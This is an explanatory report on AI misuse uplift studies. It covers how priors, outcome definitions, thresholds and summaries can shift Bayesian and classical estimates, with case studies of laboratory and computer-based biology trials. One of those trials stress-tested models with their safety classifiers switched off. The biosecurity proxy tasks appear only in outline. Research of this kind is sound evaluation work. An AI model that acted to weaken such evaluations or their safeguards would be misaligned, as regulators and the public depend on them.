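# Can AI developers bend Bayesian estimates of their own models' misuse risk, and do preregistered or outside priors prevent it?

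## Uplift studies, Bayesian analysis and the developer's interest

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model raises people's success at a task. AI developers, governments and independent researchers run these studies to judge misuse risk, such as whether a chatbot would help an untrained person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers can't let participants attempt the real crime, so participants either do a proxy task, which is a harmless substitute such as growing human cells or inserting a gene into bacteria, or write a plan that experts grade.

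The design of uplift studies comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the model and the internet or to a control group that gets only the internet, then compare the share who succeed in each. Because the assignment is random, the groups should on average differ only in access to the model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies with people who had run them. All but one were randomised controlled trials of this kind.

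Uplift is how much access to an AI model increases people's success at a harmful or proxy task, but usage varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute associates it with harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

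The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means that the model doubled the success rate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio of this form as the field's main metric. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. In a control group of five people, though, a complete lack of successes could also be due to chance.

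### Why the studies are small

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, which covered education and office work as well as weapons, ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Biology studies can be much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, had ten participants without a science background and 47 with one.

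Money and time explain part of this. Laboratory work takes weeks, participants need pay and supervision, and planning alone can take months. Rerunning the study on a developer's next model is also expensive, because people who have already learned the task are no longer novices. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this point about journal reviewers who ask for a second model, since testing one would mean recruiting a whole new group.

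Success is also rare, and adding participants only partly solves that problem. When the outcome is pass or fail, most of the information comes from the number of passes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of its kind, in which 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions each and nine completed the core sequence. Good study design also tends to make success rare. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a useful task is one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since a task that most people finish unaided leaves the model no room to help.

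Their own results show how little a study of ten people can establish. On the first attempt, three of the five participants with the model finished the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it, a risk ratio of 3. But if the model made no difference and the same four successes were distributed at random among the ten participants, the model group would still get three or more of them about 26% of the time.

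In classical, or frequentist, statistics, researchers ask how surprising the data would be if a null hypothesis, usually "no effect", were true. In a small study the data are often not very surprising under the null, so the researchers report no significant difference. Readers can easily mistake this for evidence of no uplift, when the study may only have been too small to detect any. Romero-Severson and colleagues respond by replacing formal testing with detailed description. Hong and colleagues turned to Bayesian analysis after so few people succeeded.

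### Bayes' rule and ten imaginary participants

A Bayesian analysis needs three things. The prior is a probability distribution for the size of the uplift, which the analyst states before using the study's data. The likelihood is the statistical model that gives the probability of the observed data for each possible size of uplift. Multiplying them and rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the distribution for the uplift after prior and data are combined. Write u for the unknown quantity, x for the data, π for the prior and L for the likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, π(u | x), as:

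$$\pi(u \mid x) = \frac{\pi(u)\, L(x \mid u)}{\int \pi(v)\, L(x \mid v)\, dv}$$

The integral underneath adds up the same product over every possible value v, and dividing by it does the rescaling.

Suppose an analyst studying a single group expects about one novice in ten to succeed with the model's help, and holds that belief as firmly as if ten earlier participants had produced one success and nine failures. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1, 9), and its mean is 10%. Ten real people then attempt the task and two succeed. The analyst adds the real counts to the imaginary ones, which makes 3 successes and 17 failures. The posterior is Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 3/20, or 15%.

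Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls such imaginary results pseudo-counts, and their total the prior's effective sample size. Ten imaginary people count as much as ten real ones, so the estimate is halfway between the 10% the analyst expected and the 20% the study showed. Had 100 people taken part and 20 succeeded, the same prior would have given a mean of 19%. The prior matters less as a study grows, but uplift studies are seldom large enough to make its influence small.

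The posterior also yields a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. For Beta(3, 17), the 95% credible interval runs from about 3% to 33%. A classical 95% confidence interval instead describes the procedure. Over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The Bayesian statement appeals largely because it is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it holds only for someone who accepts the prior.

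A weakly informative prior is broad and only rules out implausible values, such as a thousandfold uplift. An informative prior includes substantial outside evidence or belief and can move the result noticeably. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect, which is 1 for a risk ratio. It works against a company seeking approval in a drug trial, but it favours the developer in a misuse study, where the developer benefits from a finding of little or no uplift.

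### Where judgement enters

Somebody has to choose an outcome, a likelihood, a prior, an effect threshold, a probability cut-off and a rule for when to stop.

The choice of outcome alone can change the measured uplift, even with the same people and laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed two attempts, and after the second they count four of five successes with the model against three of five without, which lowers the risk ratio from 3 to 1.3. (In their text they mention only one further success in the control group, which would make it two of five and the ratio 2.) The control group's resources matter just as much. Paskov and colleagues describe controls that range from basic internet search to alternative software and human experts, and the better these resources are, the smaller the measured uplift.

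Analysts also make less noticeable choices when they specify the likelihood. If participants attempt five tasks, an analyst can estimate the model's effect on each task separately, or assume the effect is similar across tasks and pool the results. Pooling gives more precise estimates when data are sparse, but it relies on an assumption that those data can barely test.

Reaching a verdict from a posterior then requires two numbers, an effect threshold and a probability cut-off. The effect threshold is the size of uplift above which the risk counts as unacceptable or triggers safeguards. The probability cut-off is the minimum probability required to conclude that uplift lies above or below that threshold. For drug trials, Ji gives the rule as Pr(d > a | data) ≥ c, where d is the effect, a the threshold and c the cut-off. A developer that wants to show safety instead needs a high probability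 that the uplift is below a. In the single-group example, suppose that a success rate above 20% is unacceptable. The Beta(3, 17) posterior gives a 76% probability that the rate is below 20%, so the model passes with a cut-off of 75% but not with one of 90%.

The last choice is when to stop the study. Researchers who look at results as they arrive can stop when the answer suits them. Classical methods require a correction for repeated looks, but Bayesian updating does not include one.

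Any of these decisions can be honest, and most are unavoidable. The problem is selective reporting, when analysts try several analyses or outcomes and report those that suit them. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of the study plan, public or sealed, before they know the results. A statistical analysis plan is more detailed and fixes the outcomes, models and tests before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend preregistration to guard against developers changing their criteria under "perverse incentives". They also ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

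### Which error the developer would rather make

A sponsor pays for a study and gains from a favourable result. The sponsor of a drug trial usually wants to show an effect. The standard test suits such trials well because its null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and the sponsor must produce data strong enough to reject it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error. A 5% significance level caps the rate of that error at 5%, so few useless drugs should get through.

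For a developer that studies misuse, the favourable result is usually a finding of no effect. Many developers have published safety frameworks that tie release to risk thresholds, and a finding above the threshold means more safeguards, delay or restricted access. If the test used in drug trials is applied unchanged, a type I error is a false alarm, a claim of uplift where none exists. The test keeps false alarms rare, but it puts no fixed limit on the rate of false reassurance, which is concluding that uplift is below the effect threshold when it is not. False reassurance can be very likely in a small study, and the developer has no commercial reason to pay for a larger one.

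Published practice often favours preventing false alarms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's study of a pre-release model, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Its core test counts uplift only if the gain is statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, is at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. These requirements screen out flukes but also make real uplift easier to miss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. That is sound advice for most of science, but in a misuse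 study it means that a finding of danger requires stronger evidence.

Vaccaro and colleagues want to reverse the priorities because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers report uncorrected results alongside corrected ones, and plan studies with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of safety concern. Their example of such an uplift is a ratio of 5. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, since a model that quadrupled people's success would fall below this one. They also recommend equivalence tests, which require positive evidence that the effect lies within bounds set in advance. For misuse, only the upper bound matters. The null hypothesis becomes "uplift is at or above the threshold", so a type I error is false reassurance, and a study that is too small provides no reassurance.

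None of this assumes that any AI developer has bent an analysis. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions data, tobacco research and Merck's handling of its painkiller Vioxx as cases where companies slanted safety evidence. They also note that AI companies have sometimes presented general benchmark results selectively, and that similar concerns might arise over safety in future.

Developers can also benefit from higher risk estimates. A developer may gain trust by appearing cautious, and a model that looks dangerous also looks powerful, which can help with investors and customers. Such a developer would prefer a prior that leans towards uplift. Developers also publish some results that are not reassuring. Gupta and colleagues reported uplift in the radiological domain, and say that Amazon added safeguards and retested before broader release. Still, three of the 16 studies that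 Paskov and colleagues discussed were not going to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found uplift.

The developer can therefore influence the result with or without Bayesian methods. A classical analysis also involves choosing outcomes, models, thresholds and stopping rules, and its significance level plays much the same part as the probability cut-off. Ji adds that classical statistics was never free of priors, because researchers must guess success rates and effect sizes to decide how many people to recruit. That is true, but those guesses affect only the study's design, whereas a Bayesian prior also enters the calculation of the result. In the example above, Beta(1, 9) puts a probability of 87% on a success rate below 20% before anyone has taken part. With a cut-off of 85%, the developer could declare the model safe without running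 the study, which no reversed classical test would permit. However, a critic can replace a published prior with another and redo the calculation, which nobody can do with an outcome that the analyst tried and left out.

Analysts can already influence a conclusion by choosing outcomes, models and when to stop collecting data. The question is therefore how much further they can push it, with the same data, by also choosing a prior, and how much of that extra influence remains once the prior is preregistered, set by outsiders or subject to a regulator's rules.

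## What published uplift studies show about their analysts' choices

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has an unusually full public record. The researchers registered a plan before participants began work and a more detailed one before unblinding, disclosed what they changed, and put their code online. The trial also had industry funding, and the researchers added a Bayesian analysis after seeing the results. Together, these features make it a good case for examining how much discretion an analyst has.

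### Who paid for the Hong trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The money came from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. The Forum's members include companies whose models the participants used, so the Forum would presumably prefer a finding of little uplift.

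According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the team carried it out. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on an advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication, so an industry representative had some say in whether the results came out. Such a review is reasonable, since a paper about novices trying to make viruses could contain dangerous details. However, the researchers do not explain how the board reached decisions or whether one member could have blocked publication. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with study design and operations.

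### The preregistered design and its result

The tasks simulate reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. After a warm-up with micropipettes, participants attempted the three tasks of the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. A fifth task, measuring RNA, opened later in the study. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

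An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The random numbers came from a public source at times the team had preregistered, so nobody could redraw the groups until they looked favourable. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Several design choices affect the size of the uplift before any statistical analysis. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. Participants in both groups could read online forums but could not post questions or use email or messaging apps. Switching off the filters probably raises measured uplift, because the models refuse less. The ban on outside help may also raise it, because people without a chatbot have more need to ask others. But participants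 had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same tools.

The team set success at all three core tasks as the primary outcome before the trial began. The table gives the results for everyone who entered the trial, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

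| Outcome | AI group (77) | Control group (76) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

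The interval for the primary outcome is very wide, ranging from AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The result is evidence against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern, but it is only weak evidence against a doubling.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were about 6%. They calculate that, at the control group's actual rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when success is rare, doubling the odds roughly doubles the chance of success.

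Nothing suggests that anyone wanted this result. The team had based its assumptions on expert advice and pilot tests, and the tasks proved harder than expected. But a developer that wanted a null result could get one in the same way, by preregistering an honest-looking test on a task that hardly anyone can finish. Preregistration would not prevent this, because it commits the developer to a test without ensuring that the test can detect an effect.

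### What changed before unblinding

The preregistration named a z-test, which assumes that the difference between two success rates roughly follows a bell curve. That assumption is unreliable when few people succeed. In the later statistical analysis plan, the researchers replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the observed successes could have been split between the two groups. Most statisticians would make the same switch. The researchers' reason was that successes were rare, so they evidently knew this by then, but they did not know which group had them.

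The switch to Fisher's test still made uplift harder to find. With nine successes in total, an ordinary z-test would show significant uplift at the 5% level if seven were in the AI group, a risk ratio of about 3.5. Fisher's test requires eight, a ratio of about 7.9. The actual split was four to five, far from either threshold, so the switch did not change the primary result.

The switch to Fisher's test may have changed the result for cell culture. Fisher's test gives P = 0.059, where P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if AI access made no difference. That is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. An ordinary z-test on the same counts gives 0.042, which would have been a significant uplift on a secondary outcome. But many statistical packages apply a small adjustment to the z-test, called a continuity correction, which brings P back to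 0.059. So even a registration that names the test can leave open whether a result is significant. The reason for the switch also hardly applies to this task, since 95 people passed it.

The second change lowered the concentration of virus that participants had to produce, from 100 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre to 20 billion. The team made this change after the study ended but before unblinding. Hong and colleagues explain that they had given participants too little plasmid to reach the original figure, and that they matched the new figure to what their own staff achieved.

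Each task also had a preregistered intermediate milestone. For virus production, it required more than 25% of the cells to take up the new genes. Ten people in each group reached it, but 14 in the AI group met the relaxed final criterion, which was therefore easier to meet than the milestone. The change also affects the primary outcome, because virus production is one of the three core tasks. The main results use the relaxed criterion, and without the counts under the original one, readers cannot tell which group the change helped. The researchers were blinded when they made the change, so they could not have chosen it to favor one group, but it may still have done so.

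The team also made smaller changes. On the second day it added an easier micropipetting standard so that more people could move on to the other tasks, and it cut the required plasmid yield from five micrograms to one before anyone had submitted a sample. The AI group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the companies released them in August, with Claude Opus 4.1 arriving only days before the trial ended. "AI access" in the results therefore refers to a set of models that changed during the trial.

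Other choices made uplift easier to find. The researchers used one-sided tests, which put the whole 5% allowance for false alarms on the side of uplift, and did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes. The choices in Amazon's study made uplift harder to find.

The study's main analysis includes all 153 participants and counts dropouts as failures. A supporting analysis includes only the 128 who met the attendance rules. There the cell culture result becomes significant, with 51 of 64 people succeeding in one group and 40 of 64 in the other (P = 0.025). A standard correction for four secondary outcomes would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the result would no longer have been significant.

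In their results section, Hong and colleagues report no statistically significant difference on any individual task in the full group. In their discussion, they write that AI access did improve cell culture performance, citing the time and attempts that people needed; the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). Both conclusions are defensible, so an analyst who wanted a reassuring summary could have reported only the first.

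### The Bayesian model that came afterwards

The researchers describe four Bayesian models, which they fitted to all five tasks together. Two are task-level models that use only the number of successes in each group. The other two are participant-level models that add a term for each person's skill. Within each pair, one model estimates the effect of AI access separately for every task. The other is hierarchical, meaning it also gives each task its own effect but pulls the effects towards their common average, most strongly where the data are sparsest.

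The skill term is needed. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, fewer than two people in the control group would have managed both. At least five did, presumably because some people are better at laboratory work.

The researchers used cross-validation to choose among the four models. It measures how well a model predicts observations it has not seen, and higher scores are better. The two models with skill terms scored −309.0 and −310.8, and the two without scored −362.7 and −364.9. In each pair, the hierarchical version scored only about two points higher. The scores therefore strongly support including skill but only weakly support pooling the tasks. However, a model that predicts well who succeeds may still misestimate the effect of AI access. Hong and colleagues report that all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although their estimates for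 individual tasks differed.

The chosen model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio is above 1. For a "typical" task of the same kind, one that nobody in the trial attempted, it gives 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 85.5%. (That upper limit happens to equal the one in the preregistered analysis, but it belongs to a different quantity.)

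The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, an apparent disadvantage for the AI group, but the model estimated a probable advantage from the same data. It also used results from the individual tasks. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five, and this evidence outweighed the nine completions of the full sequence. Much of the remaining gap between the raw ratio and the estimate comes from how often the same people succeeded at several tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus but only four completed all three core tasks, compared with nine and five in the control group. As the researchers describe it, the model has a skill term for each person but nothing that lets this overlap differ by group, so it treats the difference as chance. Chance is the most likely explanation with numbers this small, but it is still an assumption.

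The direction of this change is some evidence against bias in favor of the industry funder. The preregistered result, with slightly fewer successes in the AI group and no significant difference, was already about as convenient as possible for AI developers. The researchers then voluntarily added an analysis that made uplift look more likely than not.

The same analysis also lowered the upper limit for the core sequence from 2.62 to 2.35, and a safety decision may depend more on that limit than on the central estimate. If a developer's effect threshold were a ratio of 2.5, only the preregistered interval would include it, so the developer could cite the later Bayesian analysis as reassurance. Hong and colleagues use the upper limit for a typical task in this way, presenting the exclusion of effects above 2.6 as a basis for policy discussions. Whether a post-hoc analysis favours the developer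 therefore depends on which number the decision uses.

In the methods section, the researchers describe their priors only as "weakly informative" and give no values, but anyone can find the values in the public code and rerun the analysis with others. The prior for how much the effect of AI access varies from task to task deserves the closest look, though an ordinary reader would not think of it as a belief about misuse risk. Five tasks provide little information about that variation, so the estimate depends partly on the prior, which therefore affects the width of the interval for a new, "typical" task.

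Another problem with the idea of a typical task is that the model treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of laboratory tasks, although the team picked them to represent one workflow. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, had to complete some before starting others, and had no access to the RNA task until session 23 of 39. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these features prevent a clean estimate of the effect on any single task. Pooling does not remove that problem, because it combines the same task results.

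A second Bayesian analysis measured how far participants got. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. For each task, they estimated the odds that someone in the AI group would reach a later step than someone in the control group. The posterior probability that AI access helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. The choice of steps also affected the result. On the preregistered milestones, the AI group was ahead on three of the four tasks and tied on virus production, but none of the differences was significant. The virus production milestone required 25% of cells to take up the new genes. The corresponding step on the finer scale required only 5%, and the AI group led at that level. The researchers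 say they used the finer scale because the milestones came too late in each task to register early progress. That reason is sensible, but someone choosing a scale after the fact could find sensible reasons for several others.

### The interval in the public summary

Few policymakers will read the statistical methods, but Active Site also published a short account of the trial for a general audience. The account reports no significant difference in success rates for the primary outcome (5% against 7%). It then mentions wide confidence intervals and gives a "best estimate" that uplift for the average novice is between 0.69 and 2.4.

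Those figures match the post-hoc Bayesian interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The confidence interval for the preregistered outcome was 0.24 to 2.62. The summary does not say that the range comes from a different analysis, or that the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. A reader would naturally take the range for the uncertainty around the 5% and 7%.

The substitution looks like simplification. The summary refers readers to the full paper, where the labels are correct, and the lower half of the preregistered range, in which AI access makes people much worse at biology, is not very plausible. Still, the substitution makes the trial look more precise than its preregistered analysis was. A summary can therefore mislead without a bad prior or a false number if it moves an interval from one analysis to another and leaves out the label.

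### A pilot study without a prior

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues involved no Bayesian analysis, so there was no prior that anyone could skew. The laboratory's research programme paid for the pilot, and OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT. The paper contains no mention of preregistration.

Its result still depends on how success is defined. The risk ratio was 3 after one attempt and 1.3 after two. The table of individual results supports the second figure, showing two further successes in the control group. The researchers also tested chemically for proinsulin, the protein participants were trying to make, and their methods section defines success as detecting it. By that definition, there were three successes in the model group and two in the control group, a risk ratio of 1.5. Chance alone would give the model group at least as large a lead half the time, both on this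 count and on the count after two attempts.

Expert help during the study also narrowed the gap. When volunteers got stuck, an expert briefly helped them so that everyone could get through as much of the procedure as possible. This helped show where people fail, but it gave the control group some of the assistance that a chatbot was supposed to provide. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore warn against treating the control group's success rate as ground truth. They publish each participant's daily results, which is better protection than a sophisticated analysis for a study this small, because readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

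### A fourfold uplift from computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

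The description of the design mentions no preregistration, and some of its procedures were looser than those of the Hong trial. Participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, which is weaker than random assignment because people can predict which condition comes next. Participants with a science background were assigned randomly. Partway through, the researchers stopped collecting data on one set of questions because some participants had found them online. They kept another set with a similar problem, on the grounds that few of its questions were affected, and asked participants not to look at the answers. They also added Claude Opus 4 when it came out. The people who collected the data did not see results until the end, so they could not have timed these decisions to suit the outcome.

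At least one choice made a large effect less likely. For a difficult virology task, the researchers gave all novices the scientific paper that described the method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced how much AI could help, since finding the right paper is part of the work.

The two trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and both recruited novices. Yet the lower limit of the computer-based trial's interval, 2.63, is just above the upper limit of the laboratory trial's, 2.62. The computer-based trial's ratio compares the accuracy of answers, while the laboratory trial's compares the completion of physical work. A sponsor chooses between these measures when it decides which study to fund. The post-hoc Bayesian model multiplied the estimate for the core tasks by about 1.7, whereas the computer-based trial's estimate is about three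 times the Bayesian figure for a typical laboratory task.

A developer that wanted a low risk estimate would therefore do better to fund laboratory work than to adjust a prior. It could also easily defend that choice, because growing cells is closer to making a weapon than answering questions is. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies, including OpenAI's 2024 *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, tested written planning or information retrieval.

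### What developers have reported about their own models

Anthropic has run its own uplift trials with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes them as sustained internal trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 that showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. That finding contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter AI Safety Level 3. The same paper describes earlier uplift studies in general as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants in some cases.

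Anthropic let its trial results count towards tighter safeguards, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Amazon reported finding radiological uplift, a result it would presumably have preferred not to get. Both cases are some evidence against the suspicion that developers use small studies to reassure people.

Two such cases are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a developer's study always favors the developer. They are weaker evidence about how developers handle borderline results. Companies choose which internal trials to describe and in how much detail. A harder test would be a trial in which uplift fell close to the company's effect threshold, so that changing the outcome or prior could change whether the estimate crossed it.

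### Analyses that never reach a paper

Hong and colleagues write that they fitted "a range of Bayesian regression models", and they describe four. There is no sign that they tried others and left them out. But they disclose two sets of participants, four models and two quantities to estimate (the core sequence and the typical task), which makes 16 possible risk ratios with the priors unchanged. With three reasonable priors there would be 48.

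A team that computed all 48 and published the most convenient one could produce a paper that looks much like an honest one. Public code would not reveal the selection, because analysts upload the version they want to keep. The preregistration would not reveal it either, because it covers the planned outcomes and tests but gives readers no way to check a model the team thought of later. Readers of the Hong trial can at least see which analyses came first and give the later ones less weight. When a study has no registered plan, readers can't see that order.

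Entire studies can go unreported in the same way. Paskov and colleagues discussed unpublished studies that outsiders know about only because the people who ran them agreed to be interviewed. When a company tests its own model in-house, outsiders usually cannot tell how many trials it ran.

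## How far priors, models and thresholds can move one result

The main result of the Hong trial was that 4 of 77 people in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the control group completed the core sequence. These counts are enough to calculate how far an analyst could move the conclusion without changing the data. The calculations below are illustrative and use a hypothetical decision rule. Neither Hong and colleagues nor any AI developer has published them.

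Suppose a developer will release an AI model without extra safeguards only if there is less than a 5% probability that access to the model at least doubles people's success rate. The effect threshold is then a risk ratio of 2, and the probability threshold is 5%.

### Three priors, one trial

Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio. On that scale no uplift is 0, doubling and halving are equally far from it, and the uncertainty is closer to a bell curve. The observed ratio of 0.79 becomes −0.236. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, is:

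$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{77}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.651$$

The numbers of successes, 4 and 5, determine almost all of this, and the group sizes hardly matter.

If the prior and the uncertainty in the data both follow a bell curve, updating takes two short formulas. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, write them in terms of precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

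$$\delta' = \delta + \kappa, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\mu\,\delta + x\,\kappa}{\delta'}$$

Here x is the estimate from the data and κ is its precision, μ and δ are the prior's mean and precision, and μ′ and δ′ are the posterior's. The posterior precision is the sum of the other two precisions, and the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by precision.

Consider three priors for the log risk ratio:

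- A flat prior treats every value as equally plausible. Its precision is zero, so the posterior depends only on the data.
- A sceptical prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Someone who holds it is 95% sure, before the trial, that the true ratio lies between one half and double.
- A forecast-based prior has its centre at a ratio of 2.25, because experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it gives a 95% range from 0.84 to 6.

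The data have a precision of 1/0.651², or 2.36, and the sceptical prior has a precision of 1/0.35², or 8.16. The posterior precision is their sum, 10.52, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.308. The posterior mean is −0.236 × 2.36 / 10.52, or −0.053. The threshold for doubling is ln 2, or 0.693, which is 2.42 standard deviations above that mean. Under a normal posterior, the probability of exceeding that threshold is 0.8%.

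| Prior | Probability of at least doubling, before the trial | Same, after the trial | Probability of at least tripling, after the trial | Posterior median ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | undefined | 7.7% | 2.0% | 0.79 (0.22 to 2.83) |
| Sceptical | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.95 (0.52 to 1.74) |
| Forecast-based | 59% | 25% | 4.4% | 1.53 (0.70 to 3.32) |

The bell curve is a rough approximation because there are so few successes. For example, the flat-prior interval is slightly wider than the published confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

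Only the sceptical prior brings the probability of doubling below 5%. It supplies 78% of the posterior precision and, at these success rates, carries as much weight as another trial of about 530 people that found exactly no difference. Before any data, the probability of doubling under this prior is 2.4%, so the developer could have cleared the AI model without running the trial. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the control group, the same calculation would give 4.8%, and the AI model would still clear a threshold meant to catch doubling.

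The forecast-based prior is nearly as decisive in the other direction. With five successes in the control group, the probability of doubling would have stayed above 5% even if only one person in the AI group had succeeded. A developer held to this prior would have had almost no chance of clearing its AI model with a trial of this size.

The result depends on the prior's spread as well as its centre. If the centre stays at 2.25 and the standard deviation rises to 1, the probability of doubling falls from 25% to 13%. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25 instead, the probability rises to 47%. When a forecaster supplies only a best guess, the analyst chooses the standard deviation.

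The trial data can't show which prior is right. Held and colleagues describe a check, proposed by the statistician George Box, of how surprising the observed result would be if a given prior were correct. A result at least this far from the prior's centre would occur about 75% of the time under the sceptical prior and about 20% of the time under the forecast-based prior. Neither figure is low enough to discredit its prior, so a developer and a critic could each defend the prior that suits them without contradicting the trial.

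### Moving the threshold

If the developer raises the effect threshold from doubling to tripling, the AI model passes under all three priors. If the threshold is Vaccaro and colleagues' fivefold increase, none of the three probabilities exceeds 0.3%.

Here, changing the prior affects the probabilities more than changing the threshold does. Replacing the forecast-based prior with the sceptical one divides the probability of a doubling by about 32, while raising the threshold to a tripling divides the forecast-based figure by less than 6. But raising the threshold is the more dependable way to get a favourable verdict, because it works even if a critic insists on the least favourable of the three priors. It is also easy to defend without statistics, because the developer only has to argue that a doubling in novices' success at a laboratory task is tolerable, and there is no agreement on whether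 it is.

The choice of probability cut-off gives the developer a little more room to change the result. If the developer accepted a 10% chance of doubling instead of 5%, the AI model would pass with the flat prior too, but still not with the forecast-based one.

A developer could avoid some of this by reporting the lowest threshold that its AI model clears and letting others decide whether that is acceptable. At the 5% cut-off, that threshold is a ratio of 1.57 with the sceptical prior, 2.30 with the flat prior and 2.93 with the forecast-based prior.

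### Working backwards from the verdict

An analyst can also use Bayes' rule in reverse, by fixing the conclusion and solving for the prior that would produce it from the data. Held and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 applied it to extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior. Suppose someone correctly guesses three random digits in a row, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening by luck. A sceptic who still thinks luck is the more likely explanation must then defend prior odds on extrasensory perception of less than 1 in 1,000.

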